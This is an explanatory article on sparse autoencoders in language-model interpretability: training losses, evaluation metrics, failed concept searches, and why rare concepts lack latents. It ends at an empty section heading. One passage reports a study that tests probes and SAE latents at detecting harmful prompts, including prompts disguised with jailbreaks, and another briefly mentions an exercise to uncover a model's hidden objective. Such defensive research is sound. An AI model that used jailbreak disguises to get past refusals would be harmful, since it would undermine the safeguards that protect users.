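# Why sparse autoencoders miss concepts, mix them together, and sometimes fail on fine-tuned models

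## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its quality is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long list. Researchers hope each item stands for one concept a person could name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method spread from 2023 onwards through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It appeals to researchers partly because they don't have to supply the concepts in advance, and partly because individual neurons, the more obvious units to study, are hard to interpret.

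### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, which compute this prediction through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces vectors (lists of numbers) called activations.

SAE work on larger models has mostly used activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back in, so a layer can affect later ones only through the stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Individual entries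 have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. If the residual stream holds concepts, it holds them as directions, which researchers have to find.

Inside its layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons promising units to interpret. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

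The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular, and a network can give each concept one of those. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when this helps the network. Because the directions overlap a little, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others, an effect called interference. If most concepts are absent from most tokens, two overlapping concepts seldom occur together, and the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs the harm from interference. The paper's simplest case has five concepts and two dimensions. When all five are always present, the best the network can do is represent the two most important and drop the rest, but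 when each is rare, it does better by representing more. When a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several concepts.

A neuron can mix concepts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with an example of four equally likely, mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by its own token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either of the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

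### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An SAE tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector **x** with *n* entries and computes a much longer vector **f** with *M* entries, nearly all of them zero. From **f** it then rebuilds **x** as well as it can:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

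The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets **b**, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. Each of the *M* units is a latent. Many papers use the word "feature" instead, but that word also refers to the concepts that the language model itself is supposed to represent, and the two need not match. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" for this reason. A latent fires on a token when its entry *fᵢ* is above zero. Its decoder direction **d**ᵢ, one column of the decoder matrix, is the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The number *M* is the dictionary width, commonly between about 16,000 and a million.

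With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write the same vector as a sum, so reconstruction alone settles nothing. Sparsity has to do the choosing. The training loss therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty *S* on latent activity, weighted by the coefficient λ. Neither term measures whether the learned directions match concepts, so researchers have to check that after training.

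Three versions of σ account for most SAEs in use:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) to push most of the others there too.
- A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values on each token, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, explain.
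- A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, meaning that latents activate less strongly than they should. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single latent whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is smallest at *f* = ½, so the SAE reconstructs only half of the correct value even though it could reconstruct all of it. Training could also lower the penalty, without changing anything else, by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction long. To prevent this, researchers commonly hold the decoder directions at length 1, or multiply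 each activation by the length of its direction before penalising it.

### A worked example

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, **x** = (3, 0.5), and a JumpReLU SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors, all offsets are zero, and the thresholds are 1, 0.3 and 2.5.

The encoder takes the dot product of **x** with each vector and gets 3, 0.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2. Only the first two values exceed their thresholds, so **f** = (3, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 0.5), a perfect reconstruction from two active latents.

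The third latent's 2.2 is interference. Its direction overlaps with the other two, so it scores well on an activation that they already account for. A ReLU with no offset would have kept the 2.2 and produced a reconstruction of (4.32, 2.26). A negative offset on that latent would silence it here, but would also subtract the same amount on every token where the latent should fire, which a threshold does not do.

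If training raises the second latent's threshold to 1, that latent no longer fires, the reconstruction becomes (3, 0), and the squared error is 0.25. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the total loss changes from 2λ to 0.25 + λ. The new loss is lower whenever λ is above 0.25, so minimizing it removes the second concept from the reconstruction.

### Sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In the single-token example, it fell from 2 to 1 when the second latent became inactive. A lower L0 makes each token easier to describe but, at a given dictionary width, usually makes the reconstruction worse, so L0 means little without a measure of reconstruction fidelity.

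Explained variance is the simplest such measure. It compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a dummy that always guesses the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

If the SAE's average squared error is 0.25 and always guessing the average activation gives an error of 5, the explained variance is 0.95. If the SAE's error is 6, the explained variance is −0.2, which means the SAE does worse than guessing the average. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the explained variance.

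An error that is small as a distance may still wreck the model's predictions, or a large one may leave them alone. Loss recovered addresses this. Researchers run the language model three times on the same text: once untouched, once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and once with zeros in its place. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss (CE), a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Then

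$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{recon}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means that it is worse. Gao and colleagues point out that using zeros as the baseline makes the SAE look better than it is. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction closes most of the gap. For example, with invented but plausible losses of 2.5 for the original model, 12.5 with zeros and 3.0 with the SAE, the score is 0.95, even though a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 is a serious drop in ability. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use the increase in loss, here 0.5, as their main measure. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss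 as the model with the SAE.

All these figures are averages over tokens, so missing a concept that appears once in a million tokens barely changes them. High scores also do not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could keep a separate latent for every possible activation, fire exactly one per token, and reconstruct everything perfectly, yet contain no structure. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE evaluations, therefore call the balance of sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines quality as the degree to which latents line up with meaningful features, which is what people want from an SAE. No formula measures this directly, because nobody has the true list of features to compare against.

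### Finding out what a latent means

The usual first step in interpreting a latent is to run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent activates most strongly. If the top twenty all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, a natural guess is that the latent represents the bridge. But these passages cover only the strongest activations, and the weaker ones may come from something else.

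An SAE with a million latents is too large for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. In the procedure that Karvonen and colleagues use, the model reads examples that activate a latent and proposes an automatic label. A judge model then gets fresh passages, some that activate the latent to varying degrees and some chosen at random, and predicts from the label alone which ones will activate it. The judge's accuracy is the label's score. Labels that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scores well for this feature because it includes all the cases where the feature fires, and the test barely penalizes false positives.

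Bricken and colleagues distinguish two properties of a good label. Specificity means the concept is usually present when the latent is on, and sensitivity means the latent is usually on when the concept is present. A concept feature, meaning a latent that fires when a given concept is present and rarely otherwise, needs both. Top examples can only test specificity, because they include only passages where the latent fired.

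Researchers can also intervene on a latent while the model runs. To steer with the latent, they add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, replacing **x** with **x** + α**d**ᵢ, and observe how the output changes. A common variant holds the latent at a fixed high value. To remove a latent's contribution, they subtract *fᵢ*(**x**)**d**ᵢ. In the worked example, removing the first latent changes the activation from (3, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the later layers then use the changed activation.

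Interventions are a partly independent check, because SAE training uses only the activations, not what the model does with them. A latent might reflect a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's predictions. This is less likely if steering with a supposed Arabic-script latent makes the model write Arabic script. However, steering is an easier test to pass than setting latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues observe that steering with a few latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing erases a concept only if all the latents that carry it have been found.

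### Three bodies of training data

It is easy to speak of "the training data" of an SAE and mean any of three things.

A language model learns from its pre-training text, which largely determines which concepts it represents. To train an SAE, researchers run text through the finished model, keeping its weights fixed, and fit the SAE to the recorded activations. This text can be much smaller than the pre-training text. Bricken and colleagues trained their language model on 100 billion tokens and their SAE on 8 billion activation vectors. The text can also come from a different source. Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on text like that used to pre-train its predecessor, Gemma 1. A model may therefore represent a concept well even though the concept rarely appears in the SAE's training text, and an SAE isn't trained to reconstruct activations that never occur in its training data.

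Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, such as conversations that turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant. This changes the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model. The same sentence then gives slightly or considerably different activations. Researchers can train a new SAE on the fine-tuned checkpoint. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this with the fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can also reuse an existing SAE from the base model, the checkpoint before fine-tuning, which takes less compute. Using an SAE from one checkpoint to describe another is called transfer. When transfer works badly, the cause may be the changed weights or a kind of text that was missing from the SAE's training data. Researchers can identify the cause only with a comparison that holds one of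 these fixed.

SAEs fail in three main ways. Users can search for a concept and find no latent for it, however wide the dictionary is. A latent that seems to represent a single concept, judging by its top examples, can mix several concepts, or a concept with a language. And an SAE trained on a base model can fail to describe the fine-tuned version.

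## What a failed search for a concept can and cannot show

### How a search works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an SAE has a latent for sarcasm. They collect sarcastic and sincere passages, keep the two sets as alike as possible in topic, length and format, and run both through the language model. They then rank the latents by how well they separate the sets. Common scores are the difference between a latent's average activation on the two sets and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent. For each of the top few latents, the researchers read the automatic label and some new passages on which the latent fires. They can also compare the latent's decoder direction with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect the concept directly from the model's activations. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical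 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If no latent passes these checks, they try other layers and dictionary widths.

Published searches often skip some of these steps. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt containing the concept, and a human rater then judged whether any of the top five automatic labels named that concept as the main thing the latent responds to. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word game Taboo, looked for latents matching each forbidden word. It searched only one layer of Gemma 3 4B at one width (65k), although SAEs were available at four depths, so an empty result would leave the other three depths untested.

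Searches that rely on labels have a further weakness. In *Follow the Features* (2026), researchers ranked latents to choose training data, then looked up the top four in Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. Three had no recorded examples, and one of those had no label either. The fourth had both, but its strongest examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which didn't clearly fit the label. Labels can also be too broad. *SAGE* (2025) describes a unit that Neuronpedia labelled as detecting negative contractions with "n't", when it detected only "can't". (The unit came from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE.)

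Trying several layers and widths has become easier. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) presents SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262k for finding latents tied to behavioural traits, and adds that 16k and 65k may also be useful. There is some evidence that width matters. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4k latents reappeared in every wider one up to 131k, but SAEs with 65k and 131k latents recovered labelled concepts best on average.

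Well-documented cases of a named concept that stayed missing at several SAE widths are hard to find. The closest is a remark by Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a study of answerability, which is a model's ability to recognise whether it can answer a question. They tried some SAEs for Llama 3 and couldn't find latents for answerability. They don't give the layers, widths or criterion for success, so readers can't tell how thorough the search was.

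### Explanations for an empty result

The model may lack the concept. The easiest check is to ask it to sort the same passages into sarcastic and sincere. If it can, it must represent something relevant somewhere. If it can't, a linear probe is still worth training, because a model may hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. Researchers have to test the probe on passages it wasn't trained on, because a probe with thousands of activation entries as inputs can separate a small training set by luck. If the model fails and so do probes at every layer, the model probably lacks the concept, although it could also store the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read and that an SAE would also have trouble capturing.

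A search can also fail because the model has the concept but the SAE has no latent for it. To measure how much information about the concept the SAE has lost, researchers can train one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. If the second probe is much less accurate, the SAE has discarded information about the concept. If it is just as accurate, the information has survived without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can use a combination of related latents to refer to one specific concept.

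The concept may be spread over many latents. This can be tested by rebuilding the probe's direction as a weighted sum of *k* decoder directions and measuring how the fit improves as *k* grows. A latent whose cosine similarity with the probe is 0.6 accounts for 0.36 of the probe direction's squared length. If a second latent, perpendicular to the first, also has a similarity of 0.6, the two together account for 0.72, and their combined direction has a similarity of √0.72, about 0.85. The fit should be compared with the fit for random directions at the same *k*, because an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions and can rebuild almost any direction once *k* is large enough.

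In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), the best single latent for each of 17 concepts in Gemma 2 2B had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to 0.84 with the concept's direction, so it accounted for 26% to 71% of the direction's squared length. Chance is unlikely to explain values this high, because even the best of a million uniformly random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would usually reach only about 0.1. But most of these concepts have a substantial part that no single latent captures. The result comes from one model, and the researchers treat it as a consistency check.

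A concept such as sarcasm can also be split across several latents, with one firing on sarcastic reviews and another on sarcastic dialogue. To find these latents, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) picks the latent whose firing best matches the labels, sets aside the cases it covers, and repeats this on the remaining cases until another latent no longer helps. In tests on image models, groups of up to three latents matched human-labelled attributes better than single latents did across four types of SAE, but all the groups still scored well below linear probes.

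Finally, the search may have missed a suitable latent because the latent was at another layer, had a poor label, or responded to cases that the test passages did not include. The latent may also have failed the test because of feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short". To check the procedure, researchers can run it on a concept that the SAE is known to have, with the same number of passages and the same criterion. If that search fails too, the failure to find a sarcasm latent is only weak evidence that none exists. The control concept should be about as subtle as the target, since almost any procedure will find a latent for French text.

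Better labels alone can turn a failed search into a successful one. Earlier work reported that latents for depth and perspective were unique to SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) generated new descriptions of the latents in an SAE for a different image model, SigLIP, partly by steering with each latent and having a language model describe the effect. Searching those descriptions by meaning turned up latents that seemed to represent both concepts, though the paper calls this finding anecdotal.

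### Chance matches in wide dictionaries

Searching a wider dictionary raises the risk of a false match, because every extra latent is another chance to fit the test passages by luck. If a test uses ten sarcastic passages and ten sincere ones, and each latent fires on a passage with probability one half regardless of content, a given latent has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1 in 1,048,576) chance of firing on all the sarcastic passages and none of the sincere ones. With 16,384 latents, there is about a 1 in 64 chance that at least one matches this way. With 1,048,576 latents, the expected number of matches is one. Real latents fire less often and are not independent of each other, so the actual figures will differ, but the risk still grows with width. Testing a matching latent on new passages will usually show whether the match was luck.

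Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with an untrained SAE with random weights. For each attribute in two sets of labelled images (birds and everyday scenes), they found the best-matching latents and computed the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the attribute is present when the latents fire) and recall (sensitivity) into one number between 0 and 1. The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as they widened it from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both image sets and both image models. They therefore subtracted the untrained score from the trained one at each width. After this correction, wider SAEs did not always score higher. On the bird images, with activations from the image model CLIP, one of the four SAE types peaked at 256 latents, another at 512 and a third at 2,048.

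They also tested whether the matched latents switch on or off when the attribute itself changes. For this they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the matching score kept rising as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. So the wider dictionaries contained latents that fitted the labels better but tracked the attribute less well. In the everyday scenes, the four images that most strongly activated one latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one of them had no visible ball.

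These dictionaries are small compared with those for language models, and the exact peaks may not carry over. Researchers can still use the method on language models by running the same search on an untrained SAE of equal width and testing the top-scoring latent on pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's apparent success comes from training. They began with artificial data, so that they knew which directions an SAE should find. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. To make recovery easier, they matched the SAEs to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A direction's recovery score was its cosine similarity with the closest decoder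 direction.

They tested four types of SAE: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic setting, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four types then reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

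A search for most of these directions would therefore have failed although all of them were in the data, and the explained variance would not have revealed the problem. The artificial directions occur independently of each other, which is unrealistic, but TopK again did best when the researchers repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many latents it could use per token, while the other types ranged from 0.31 to 0.50.

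For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random decoder directions. The soft-frozen version lets them move but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The frozen-encoder version keeps its random encoder directions and learns only the decoder and the thresholds above which latents fire. They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B.

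The table below shows some of the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five latents for a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing column measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

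| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels scored nearly the same on average for the trained SAE (0.90) and the soft-frozen one (0.88). TopK's advantage on artificial data also disappeared here, since its partly random versions performed close to the trained one, as with the other SAE types.

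Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. In their own significance tests, trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, did better at single-latent probing in 21 and did better at editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the remaining differences may also be real. The baselines are also only partly random. A frozen-decoder SAE still learns when each latent should fire, and probing depends on that. A soft-frozen decoder direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to its starting point, which is within the range that *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports for ordinary SAEs.

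The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for a concept search because training never changes the directions its latents respond to. The best of its 73,728 random directions reached an accuracy of 0.64, beating guessing by about 60% as much as the trained SAE did. A latent that separates two sets of text moderately well is therefore weak evidence of a concept feature. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

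### Concepts that probes can read and single latents cannot

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares SAEs with probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team counted a prompt as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 1,014 of the same kind, plus 3,850 from other datasets with jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

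Linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the first test set and above 0.999 on the second. A classifier based on the best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A classifier based on about 20 latents fit the training prompts and did well on the first test set, but was distinctly worse on the second. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

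The team also ran the reconstruction check, in which probes on the original SAEs' reconstructions lost 0.002 on the first test set and 0.048 on the second. The model clearly contains the information, and the SAE keeps most of it but spreads it over many latents. These results don't settle whether the SAE is at fault, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, as Smith and colleagues note. In that case, the probe is combining many smaller concepts, and the SAE should not have a latent for harmful intent.

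The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave them lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better to new kinds of prompt. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, so a negative result was evidence against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. He would prefer a test in which people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those latents. A member of the team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a gap this large implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team also based its decision on other failed applications and known flaws in SAEs.

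Marks's objection is a good one for comparisons on unfamiliar prompts. It matters less to the question of whether the SAE has a latent for harmful intent, because the single-latent classifier failed on the prompts it was trained on.

The results for answerability were more mixed. Heindrich and colleagues searched SAEs with 131k latents, at layers 20 and 31 of a chat version of Gemma 2, for latents that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. At layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, and linear probes reached about 0.9. The researchers then tested both on four other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on equations with a missing variable. Some of the top latents matched the probe on SQuAD-style questions, and some did better than it on questions about real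 and invented celebrities. The latents did badly on yes/no questions. Combining latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

At layer 20, the latents from the SQuAD search mostly did worse. But when the researchers looked again, they found latents at that layer that the SQuAD search had missed and that worked well for the equations, the celebrity questions and the yes/no questions. Someone who tested only the SQuAD latents could have concluded that the SAE had nothing for those cases. The result is direct evidence that a standard search can miss good latents, and suggests that researchers should draw their test passages from several sources before reporting a concept as missing. It is weaker evidence of a general answerability latent, since the latents that worked were specific to certain kinds of question.

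### SAEs as a tool for discovery

Some researchers reply that detecting known concepts is the wrong test, because a probe needs labelled examples, whereas an SAE needs no labels and might find concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind accept part of this, having found SAEs useful for cleaning their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this difference with linear probes alone, and fixing it probably helped the probes too.

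When SAEs are used for discovery, they should also be compared with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. One method was to train a linear probe and read the ordinary text on which it scored highest. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe their results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. Marks mentions that when teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective in an exercise, searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative to SAEs. These comparisons cover only a few tasks and mostly concern patterns in datasets. They are weaker evidence about finding unexpected concepts inside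 a model, where there may be no training data to search.

Marks himself attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He sees more value in controlling concepts that people can name but have no clean labelled data for. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Researchers picked out the gender-related latents by hand and removed their influence without any gender labels. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common in practice, because people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

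Failed searches for known concepts matter even when an SAE is used mainly for discovery. Someone browsing its latents can't find a concept that has no latent, so the share of known concepts that are missing gives a rough idea of how many unknown ones are missing. In the artificial data with uneven frequencies, someone inspecting every latent in a JumpReLU, BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE would have found fewer than a tenth of the features.

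## Why a wider dictionary may still lack a rare concept

Trying a wider SAE after a failed search turns up some concepts that narrower ones lack, but the necessary width seems to grow in proportion to how rare the concept is. Some concepts are so rare that no existing SAE is wide enough to have a latent for them, even if the language model has learned them well.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

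The main evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs of three widths on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They checked how completely the SAEs covered families of concepts, such as the boroughs of London. Even in the widest SAE, with 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even though the model could list every borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them.

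To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each one appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that were rare or absent in the text did not. Wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed for a concept to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

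In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That number can be much smaller than the dictionary width because some latents are dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
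|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers divided out the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. They concluded that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with on the order of a billion live latents. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since their widest SAE had only about one-eightieth as many.

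The frequency counts contain some errors. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, so they missed names followed by a comma or full stop, and their count for the element lead includes sentences about leading a team. They checked only the top five labels when searching for latents, so they may have missed some, and the true figure for the boroughs may be above 60%. These errors make the thresholds approximate, but they are unlikely to have produced the same trend in four categories and at three widths. A bigger limitation is that the method only works for concepts with a distinctive name, so it cannot measure how often sarcasm occurs, for example.

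An SAE may still reconstruct a borough that has no latent of its own by combining broader latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for large non-capital cities and for places in New York State together specify New York City. The model may also represent some boroughs as combinations of broader concepts, in which case it has no separate direction for the SAE to find.

It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the model's training text or in the SAEs' training text. The SAEs' text was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The model may represent rare concepts more weakly, or the SAEs may have had too few examples of them.

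Klotz and colleagues report a similar case in an image model. Very few of their bird photographs show purple underparts, and when they retrieved four images with the latent that best matched this concept, none of the birds had purple underparts. They attribute this to the SAE having too few examples to form a latent for the concept.

### Why the training loss favours common concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this pattern follows from the training loss. Suppose that concept *i* is present on a fraction *pᵢ* of tokens. When present, it adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, perpendicular to the vectors of all other concepts. Without a latent for the concept, the SAE's squared error on those tokens is 1. With one, the error is 0, but the SAE pays the sparsity penalty λ. The latent therefore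 lowers the average loss by

$$p_i\,(1 - \lambda)$$

Each concept needs one latent, so an SAE with *N* latents reaches the lowest loss by covering the *N* most common concepts. With λ = 0.1, a latent for a concept that appears once in 1,000 tokens lowers the average loss by 0.0009, while a latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens lowers it by 0.0000009. The rare concept's latent would therefore lower the loss more if it represented any more common concept that still lacks one.

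Real concepts contribute vectors of different lengths. If concept *i* contributes a vector with squared length *sᵢ*, the saving becomes *pᵢ*(*sᵢ* − λ), so a rare concept with a long vector can outrank a more common one with a short vector. When *sᵢ* is below λ, a latent for the concept would raise the loss, so the best SAE leaves the concept out at every width. This happened to the second concept in the worked example with **x** = (3, 0.5), where the concept's vector had a squared length of 0.25. Lowering the penalty can make such a concept worth a latent.

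The derivation gives the order in which concepts get latents, but not the frequency of the rarest concept that gets one at a given width. That depends on how quickly frequencies fall from common concepts to rare ones. Templeton and colleagues speculate that concepts may follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. The last of *N* latents would then go to a concept with a frequency proportional to 1/*N*, which fits their measurements. They also point out that if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of concepts.

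Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the same pattern in artificial data. They built the data from ten groups of 80 features, with group frequencies following Zipf's law, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so rare groups got even fewer latents than their frequency alone would suggest. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two.

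### Searching at several widths

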